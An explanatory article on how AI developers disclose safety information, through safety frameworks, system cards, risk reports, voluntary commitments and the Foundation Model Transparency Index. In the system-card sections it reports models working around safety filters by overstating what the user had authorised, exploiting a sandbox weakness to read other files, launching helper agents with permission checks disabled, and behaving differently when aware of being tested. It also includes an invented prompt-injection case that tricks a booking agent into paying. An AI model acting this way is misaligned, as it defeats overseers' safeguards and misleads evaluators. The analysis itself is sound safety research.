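# What AI developers disclose about safety, and the frameworks for reporting it

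## What developers publish and what counts as safety disclosure

Safety disclosure in artificial intelligence (AI) is the release of information about the harm an AI system could do and the measures in place against it. Most of this information comes from developers, meaning the organisations that train AI models and those that build products on them. Developers publish it in several kinds of document, some of which did not exist before 2018, and for years doing so was entirely voluntary.

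Developers usually write much more about what their systems can do than about how safe they are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 AI agents (products that pursue a goal by taking actions with tools, with limited human involvement) and found that most of the developers shared little about safety, testing or effects on society. To judge such findings, readers need to know what the documents are and how much each can establish.

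### The documents in a model's life

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do when a model reaches each threshold. The developer typically writes it before training the models it will apply to, revises it often, and intends it for governments and researchers as well as its own staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first version of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. One threshold in version 3.4 (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, the company promises automated filters, access controls and security measures at least as strong as those it already uses.

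Developers publish a model card or a system card when they release a model. A model card describes the model's intended uses, test results and limits for people deciding whether to use it. A system card is longer and covers the model or product as deployed, usually including safety tests and safeguards. Its readers include customers, researchers, journalists and regulators. Companies do not use the two names consistently, so a document's title may not show which kind of information it contains.

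A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its systems pose and why it judges that risk acceptable. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, regardless of its release schedule. Each report covers all the company's public models and certain models in internal deployment, meaning use within the company. Much of the material overlaps with system cards, but in a risk report the company must also explain how it reasons from test results and safeguards to a judgement of the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

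A usage policy is written for customers and users and sets out what the developer allows them to do with a system. The developer needs one by launch and amends it as new kinds of misuse appear. Having a policy doesn't show that people follow it, but companies do build safeguards around these policies. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers an image generator inside the chatbot ChatGPT, describes filters that check users' messages for likely violations of the usage policy and block the offending requests.

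Incident reports come last because developers write them only after something has gone wrong. In them, the developer tells a regulator, the people affected or the public what happened, whom it affected and what has changed since. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, that even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every serious harm. They therefore counted incident reporting among the main tools of AI policy.

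Another type, the transparency report, is not tied to a particular moment. The developer answers a fixed list of questions set by an index, a law or an industry body, so its answers can be compared with those of other developers.

### Capability claims, safety evidence and interaction safeguards

A single announcement can mix several sorts of statement. The following one is invented, as are the company, Larkfield, and its travel-booking agent, Waypoint:

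> Waypoint completes 81% of the tasks in a public test of online booking. We planted hidden instructions on 500 web pages to trick it into spending money, and it made an unauthorised payment on nine of them. Our system card describes the method. Before every purchase, Waypoint shows the price and waits for the traveller's approval. Safety is at the heart of everything we build.

The 81% figure is a capability claim, meaning a published statement or test result about what a system can do. The trial with the 500 web pages is safety evidence, meaning published test results, methods or records that bear on whether a system causes harm. The approval step is an interaction safeguard, a feature of how people and the system interact that is designed to prevent harm. Other examples are a stop button, a notice that the user is dealing with an AI, and a referral to human help. The last sentence of the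 announcement is a statement of principle that no reader could check and no test result would contradict.

Larkfield has told its customers that the approval step exists but has given them no reason to think it works. Travellers in a hurry may approve whatever appears on the screen. To have safety evidence about the step, Larkfield would need to test how often people catch a wrong booking.

Some results are evidence about both capability and safety. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon measures a capability that is itself dangerous. Safety frameworks rely largely on tests of this kind.

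### From datasheets to voluntary commitments

The oldest of these practices is documenting datasets. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that the datasets used to train models come with datasheets, just as electronic components come with sheets listing their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Dataset creators would answer questions ranging from why they made the dataset to how it will be maintained, worded to discourage a plain yes or no. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the answers because the questions were partly meant to make creators think about what they were doing.

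Model cards followed within months. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper they presented at a conference in January 2019, asked for a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors that might affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

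Mitchell and colleagues mainly called on developers to break test results down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. Commercial face-analysis systems were already in use when researchers found that they made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The model card template has no section for attacks on a model or for the safeguards around it, which fits the narrow systems Mitchell and colleagues used as examples, one that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has since adopted model cards, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025).

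A card for one model leaves out the rest of the product that uses it. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed system cards, which give an overview of a system's components, how they interact and the data they use. Meta argued in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that the same image classifier might help flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. Meta's first card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed, and the company hoped non-experts could follow it.

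OpenAI used the name "system card" for documents that focus more on danger. The system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers hazards such as convincing but subtly false text and a greater ability to give illicit advice. It then describes how the company prepared for release, and OpenAI concedes that the resulting protections "remain brittle in some cases". OpenAI still publishes system cards of this sort, such as the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), released in April 2026.

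Governments became involved in 2023, at first by asking developers for voluntary commitments. In July of that year the White House obtained eight from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations conducted, the limitations that matter for appropriate use, the effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

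The promise was narrow. For the July signatories, the commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company releasing a slightly weaker model did not have to report on it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. It set up no mechanism to monitor compliance, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no disclosure questions, known as indicators, and looked for public documents that would justify a yes. On evidence up to the end of 2024, the 16 companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

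In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit in France. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how they chose them, according to the text reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

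Legislators have since written parts of this practice into law. The duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act include safety frameworks, documentation at release and reports of serious incidents. GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws.

### Who gets to see the information

The public version of a document is often the least detailed. The Seoul signatories promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They were still to share the withheld information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A regulator may therefore have much information that no journalist or researcher has seen.

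Customers need more practical information. AWS (2022), Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched "service cards" because customers were asking for transparency about the AI services they bought. The first three covered matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing speech, and each gave the intended uses, limitations and advice on getting good performance. Buyers can act on these cards without learning much about the risk to anyone else.

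Outside evaluators may get access to the system itself or to an unredacted report. Anthropic's policy lets it remove material from a public risk report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, provided it discloses that each redaction exists. One entry in the table of contents of its first report under the policy is "Appendix redacted". The company may withhold from an external reviewer only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and the reviewer may publish criticism, including of the redactions. But the policy requires external review only if a report covers highly capable models and has redactions serious enough to stop a reader from assessing its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it.

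Evaluators also depend on developers to provide the access they promise. Four large developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given the British government's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

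### Being safe, having evidence and publishing it

How safe a system is, what evidence exists about its safety, and what its developer publishes are separate matters. Evidence from tests and records can be missing for a harmless system as easily as for a harmful one. A developer can also keep good evidence private, or publish evidence that its system is unsafe. OpenAI published some such evidence in the GPT-4 system card, and Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. A long and candid system card may therefore describe a riskier product than a short one does.

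The 53% average may understate what the companies did, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no sufficient public document. They acknowledge that, outside the sixth commitment, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they had done. On protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of the 11 may have protected their weights well but kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. Still, Wang and colleagues think companies could probably disclose at least somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

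Published evidence can also be weak. The developer usually chooses both the tests and which results to publish. OpenAI cautioned in the DALL·E 3 card that red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, is not a comprehensive assessment of risks. Gebru and colleagues likewise said they did not intend datasheets to verify or prove what a dataset contains. Critics call it safety-washing when a company uses statements or selected results to give an impression of safety that they do not support. Readers who have only the company's own document will struggle to detect this, which is much of the reason for the independent checks that Bommasani and colleagues recommend under the motto "trust but verify".

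A missing safeguard and an undocumented one look the same from outside, so Staufer and colleagues use two labels. "None found" means that they found no public information about a feature, and "None" means that they confirmed its absence. An agent marked "None found" for an emergency stop may well have one that its developer never described.

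## What a system card contains and what it leaves out

Most of the public evidence about the safety of a new model is in its system card. Anthropic published one on 9 November 2026 with two new products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its announcement that day, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opened with feats from testing before release, including three working electronic devices designed from scratch and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem finished in 30 hours. Readers have to go to the card for the tests on weapons, hacking and deception.

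Fable and Mythos are one model in two forms. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations must apply for access to it. A result for one form may not hold for the other, so readers need to know which one Anthropic tested.

### The parts of a card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September 2026. Its layout is close to that of the November card, and the first six parts of both cover the same subjects in the same order. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

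| Part of the September card | Pages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training in outline, model versions, outside testing |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, the risk that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Hacking ability, and how well safeguards resist attack |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
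| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents, and hidden instructions that hijack them |
| Alignment | 49 | The model's own conduct, such as deceiving users or breaking rules |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, mathematics, science, professional work |

Capability results take up only about a fifth of this card's 195 pages, whereas developers generally write mostly about what their systems can do. The card spends only about a page on how Anthropic trained the model, and describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in this part of the November card. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the June models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their number of parameters, architecture, training data and training methods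 as undisclosed. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't directly check whether it included the questions in a test.

The tests for misuse start from thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework. A model reaches CB-1 if it could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the next threshold, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In the September card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it said it was somewhat uncertain.

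For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported an exercise, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which people worked on difficult scientific scenarios with the model's help. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

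Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have crossed the line. This is a serious gap because a developer that has not set a threshold in advance can decide what a result means after seeing it.

Even a numerical threshold may not determine what a developer concludes from a test. In September Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, explaining that the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to tell models apart, and that the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the test, though the use of simulated people would have been just as good a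 reason to doubt a reassuring score.

The longest part of the card covers the model's own conduct, and much of what Anthropic reports there is unflattering. An automated audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5. Monitoring of staff use inside the company found the model working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside partner saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity. It also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

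All such results depend on which safeguards were on. Anthropic sometimes tests a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, and sometimes Mythos or Fable. It also tested Mythos 5.1 on its website, claude.ai, where standing safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic commits to stating which of these it tested each time, but its descriptions are not always consistent. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and none in another.

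Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports a test of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared. The result helps show what could happen if the safeguards fail, but customers who use the model with them on can't take a failure rate from it. They would need a second test of the whole product.

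Anthropic ran most of the September tests itself. It also brought in METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, for one question: how far Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a small number of its own tests during ten business days of access, when it could see the model's reasoning. It took no payment. METR drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic then cited METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment, but this agreement is less surprising because much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

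Outside evidence may also be out of date by the time it appears. METR's (2026) section on Mythos 5.2 covers what METR had observed as of 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, in an early snapshot, a version saved partway through development. METR found the snapshot substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Four days before the card came out, METR published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic that drew on much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment for its fuller view.

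The reasoning behind a decision to release a model has become harder to find in the system card. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on the release decision process, but the September card has no section with that title. The September card gives conclusions about each risk and updates a longer argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That argument is a chain of claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Readers therefore need both documents to follow the reasoning behind the September release.

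### Comparing one developer's card with another's

Other developers divide the material differently. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards along with supporting release pages and evaluation reports, totaling roughly 476,000 words. They found that some cards concentrate on capability benchmarks while others give much more space to safety tests or deployment decisions. Developers report anywhere from a handful of quantitative tests to dozens. Even when two developers use the same benchmark, they may choose different subsets of tasks, give the model different tools or allow different amounts of reasoning.

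Campsie and colleagues responded by condensing the cards into something like Pokémon cards. Their online collection, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models. Nine are from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic, but only two are from Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, Chinese developers known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have one each. This format makes models easy to compare, but it has no room for most of the test conditions needed to compare them fairly.

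Two measures of whether models notice that they are being tested show why system cards are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, measures "verbalized metagaming", which occurs when the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. The figure for evaluation awareness in Anthropic's November card is based on the model's internal activity and includes awareness that the model never puts into words. The two figures aren't comparable, because a model could score low on OpenAI's measure just by not writing such thoughts down.

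Developers also summarise their results without giving figures. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the two models on difficult requests from real use and from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The comparison gives the direction of change but not how often either model fails, so readers have to look for the rates in the full card.

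Open-weight models come without the filters that a developer runs on its own servers, and anyone who downloads one can retrain it to refuse less. A card that covers only the developer's own chat service would therefore describe a different system from the one many people will run. Those people would need results for the model without the filters, and preferably also for a version that testers had deliberately retrained to remove its refusals.

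The length of a system card is easy to count but is an unreliable measure of openness, because a page about a benchmark score counts the same as a page about a failed safeguard. Campsie and colleagues put the average system card in their collection at about 30,700 words, with Anthropic's the longest on average. Free Systems counts 28,000 words for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's longest in the set. But 27 pages of Anthropic's September card concern the welfare of the model, which has little direct bearing on harm to users.

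A card's length also depends on how much the developer puts in other documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework in November 2025, so counting only the card's pages would miss the report. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), whereas the last entry in the September card's contents list is on page 210. These figures don't show whether Anthropic ran fewer tests for the September card or wrote it more tightly and left more to the risk report.

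### What a test with no failures can show

Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Readers can calculate part of what a test with no observed failures does establish, if the developer gives them the numbers.

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, gives its AI travel agent, Waypoint, 300 test prompts asking it to pay with stolen card details, and Waypoint refuses every time. If Waypoint would fail on a share *p* of such prompts in the long run, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 22% at a failure rate of 0.5%, so Larkfield could easily get a clean result from a system that fails once in 200 attempts. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance drops to 4.9%.

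A test conventionally rules out a failure rate at 95% confidence if that rate would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. Larkfield's test therefore rules out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million comparable uses. For any test with no failures, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. Larkfield would need about 30,000 prompts with no failures to lower that limit to 0.01%, or 100 failures in a million uses.

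To make this calculation, and to know what the answer applies to, a reader needs the following from the card:

- the number of prompts and the number of failures, since "0%" could come from 20 prompts or 20,000
- how many of the prompts were really different
- what counted as a failure, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong
- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
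- where the prompts came from and how the developer selected them

Each of these can change the result. If Larkfield wrote only 30 prompts and ran each ten times, and each prompt either always works or never does, it has 30 independent observations and the upper limit rises to nearly 10%. If an automatic judge misses a fifth of all failures, the original limit of 1% becomes about 1.2%. And if Larkfield trained the model further after testing it, the calculation describes only the earlier snapshot, which nobody is using.

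The word "comparable" is the weakest point in the calculation. Most travellers never try to pay with a stolen card, so a million ordinary bookings would produce far fewer failures than a million test prompts. But a determined thief will try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a thief who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from each refusal and may use languages or tricks that Larkfield never tried.

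The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. For the November card, Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts from its automated audit, using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it made the model behave better, the audit would understate how often the model misbehaves in real use, and a larger sample of the same scenarios would not correct the error.

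Measurements from actual use avoid part of this problem. Anthropic reported in September that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (under 100 per million) involved either a workaround it caught inside the company or, very rarely, the model launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. The figure includes only what the monitoring detected, and Anthropic's staff may use the model quite differently from the public.

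Small samples deserve the same treatment when the result is alarming. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants is 81%, but even if they were a random sample of the people Anthropic is worried about, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 96%. They were also guessing how they would have done without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who did not have it. Because Anthropic gave the counts and not only a percentage, readers can see how little they can rely on the exact figure.

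### Late, missing and corrected cards

A system card can't help people who have to make decisions about a model before the card is published. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card three weeks later, on 16 April. Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 with a model card but without a technical report like the one for Llama 3. Both companies had signed the White House commitments, but the commitment on release reports set no deadline and let companies decide how much detail was enough.

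A late system card is a bigger problem for open-weight models. Google could have withdrawn Gemini 2.5 Pro or added filters if later documentation had revealed a serious problem. Meta could not recall copies of Llama 4 that people had already downloaded, so evidence that arrived after the release could only help those people decide how to use it.

A developer can also publish a card that contains very little. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with an extensive card. People who relied on earlier versions had much less information. A count of models with and without cards would miss this difference, and it would also miss whether a card appeared on launch day or three weeks later.

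Cards that appear on time may still change after people have read them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and the company revised it two days later. Some corrections were trivial, such as changing British spellings to American ones, but others affected the evidence. Anthropic had labelled several charts of Fable's results as Mythos, and it had given the wrong effort setting for the best score on one benchmark. It also noted that the earlier text had described an initial version of its safeguards on using the model to develop other language models.

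OpenAI's revision of the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September went further into the safety evidence by clarifying which alignment tests the company had built after training the model. A test built beforehand may have influenced the training, in which case a good score is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Readers of the 3 September version could not have allowed for this as confidently. Both companies published a log of their changes, so readers who return to a card can at least see what is different.

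## How the gap between capability and safety reporting is measured

To find out whether developers in general report more about capability than about safety, researchers put the same questions to many developers and count the answers, because a few system cards are too small a sample. The most detailed count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other US universities have released three times since October 2023. It covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products, whereas the AI Agent Index covers agents that run on such models.

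*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on the flagship model each had in May 2025. Its results predate the 2026 system cards described above, and at least one low scorer, xAI, has since published a much fuller card.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. The 30 "model" indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model, what the developer forbids and how it reports misuse.

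For each indicator, Wan and colleagues wrote a definition, notes on what would earn the point, and an example of a good enough answer. The wording can be strict. For example, a company earns the point for risk evaluation only if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model.

The team contacted 23 companies and asked each to answer all 100 questions in a transparency report. Companies had four weeks, with up to two more on request. Seven sent reports. The team considered six others too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and wrote their reports itself from public documents. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they have no score.

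For the six reports it wrote, the team also used an AI agent to search the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on an average of eight. Someone still had to check everything it retrieved, since some of it only looked relevant. The comparison suggests that experts who spend weeks looking for a company's public disclosures will still overlook quite a few of them.

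Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs and settled the other 138 by discussion. Because most answers were "no", some of this agreement would be expected by chance. Two scorers who each answered "yes" at random 31% of the time (about the average at this stage) would agree on 57% of the pairs. The actual figure is well above that, so the scoring rules seem to have been fairly clear.

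Finally, the team sent each company its provisional scores. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. This raised the average score by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average.

### The 2025 scores

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last at 14.

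| Company | Model | Who wrote the report | Score | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
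| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 | new |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | new |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | 14 | new |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | new |

The top three, which sell mainly to other businesses, raise the average a good deal. The other ten companies average just under 30.

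Companies earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 upstream points (27%), 13.8 of the 30 model points (46%) and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points (49%). The spread was widest upstream, where IBM earned every point and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

Many of the 100 indicators have little to do with safety. A company earns as many points for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing its risk tests. Anthropic earned 43 of its 46 points in the two domains that contain most of the safety indicators, and only three in the upstream domain. Readers interested mainly in safety will learn more from the scores for separate groups of indicators than from the total.

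### Test results for capabilities and for risks

The Index has matching indicators for capabilities and risks, which allow a direct comparison.

| What the company disclosed | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the capabilities it trained for, or of the risks it considered | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Test results, published with the model | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
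| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 of 13 | no such indicator |

Every company except Midjourney published capability results with its model, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for publishing risk results at release. The gap is specifically in results, because most companies did list the risks they had considered, and fewer listed the capabilities they had trained for.

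Most of this gap does not show in the averages for the two groups of indicators. Companies averaged 40% on capabilities and 32% on risks, a difference of only eight percentage points. The capability average is low because no company earned the point for train-test overlap and almost none earned the one for repeatable tests.

Both of those indicators concern how much readers can trust a result. If a model saw the test questions during training, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Small differences in prompts or code can also change a score considerably, so Wan and colleagues gave the reproducibility point only for open code and prompts. Capability results were far more common than risk results but almost as hard to verify.

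Fewer companies answered as the questions about safeguards became more specific. Eight listed the safeguards they had added in the later stages of training, five said which risk each one was meant to reduce, and three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of whether the safeguards worked. None released what outsiders would need to repeat those tests. Seven companies also published risk thresholds, the levels at which they would hold back a model or test it further. At most four of those seven published risk results with the model, so at least three gave readers no results to compare with the thresholds.

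Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that companies "tend to disclose evaluations of model capabilities and risks", but their count supports this only for capabilities. Their rule excluding late results may explain part of the difference. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, after it had already promoted the model as one that "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Google received no point for risk evaluation, possibly because the card was late, though Wan and colleagues don't give a reason. Accepting late results would probably have raised the count above four.

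### The fall from 58 to 40

The average score was 58 in 2024, so it fell by about 17 points in a year. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, reports the drop under the heading "AI companies grew less transparent this year". Some companies did become less transparent, but the two averages cover different sets of companies, and the team that calculated them used different questions and partly different methods of gathering answers each year.

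Changes in which companies were scored account for more than half of the fall. The nine companies with scores for both years lost about six points on average. The five that left the Index had scored higher in 2024 than those nine, so their departure lowered the average by roughly another three points. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and account for the remaining eight or so. Their scores can't show a decline in transparency, because the team had never scored them before.

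Even the six points don't measure conduct alone, because the team also changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were made by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. The team deliberately raised the standard for several. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

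Some changes made points easier to earn. The team asked for the five largest data sources instead of all of them, and gave a point to companies that said they lacked a piece of information and named the supplier who had it. Nobody has rescored the 2024 models with the 2025 questions, so the net effect of the changes is unknown.

Who wrote the reports also changed. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but the team had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025. A company that writes its own report can disclose information that wasn't public before, and in 2024 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25.

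Companies that are less open may also be less willing to write reports, which would widen that gap. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or open weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5, so the report writers were somewhat more open to begin with.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team contacted more companies in 2025, including some that may never have been likely to agree. Among the nine companies in both editions, the number taking part fell only from nine to seven.

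### What companies stopped disclosing

Clearer evidence of a decline comes from companies that disclosed information about one model and then withheld it for the next. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) and gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. It disclosed none of these in 2025, despite having the third-highest score. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta had said it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use without the number of chips.

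Two of the examples directly concern safety. For Llama 2, Meta published the categories of behaviour it trained the model to avoid, including help with crime, hateful content and unqualified medical advice. Wan and colleagues found nothing similar for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in the GPT-4 system card how its reviewers and automated classifiers detect misuse, and when it warns, suspends or bans users. The o3 card has much less on enforcement. It includes, for example, a remark that the model can refuse to call the image generator if a prompt may break the rules.

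The older statements are still public, but they describe older models. Readers who want to know how OpenAI enforced its rules for o3 would have to assume that its statements about GPT-4 still applied.

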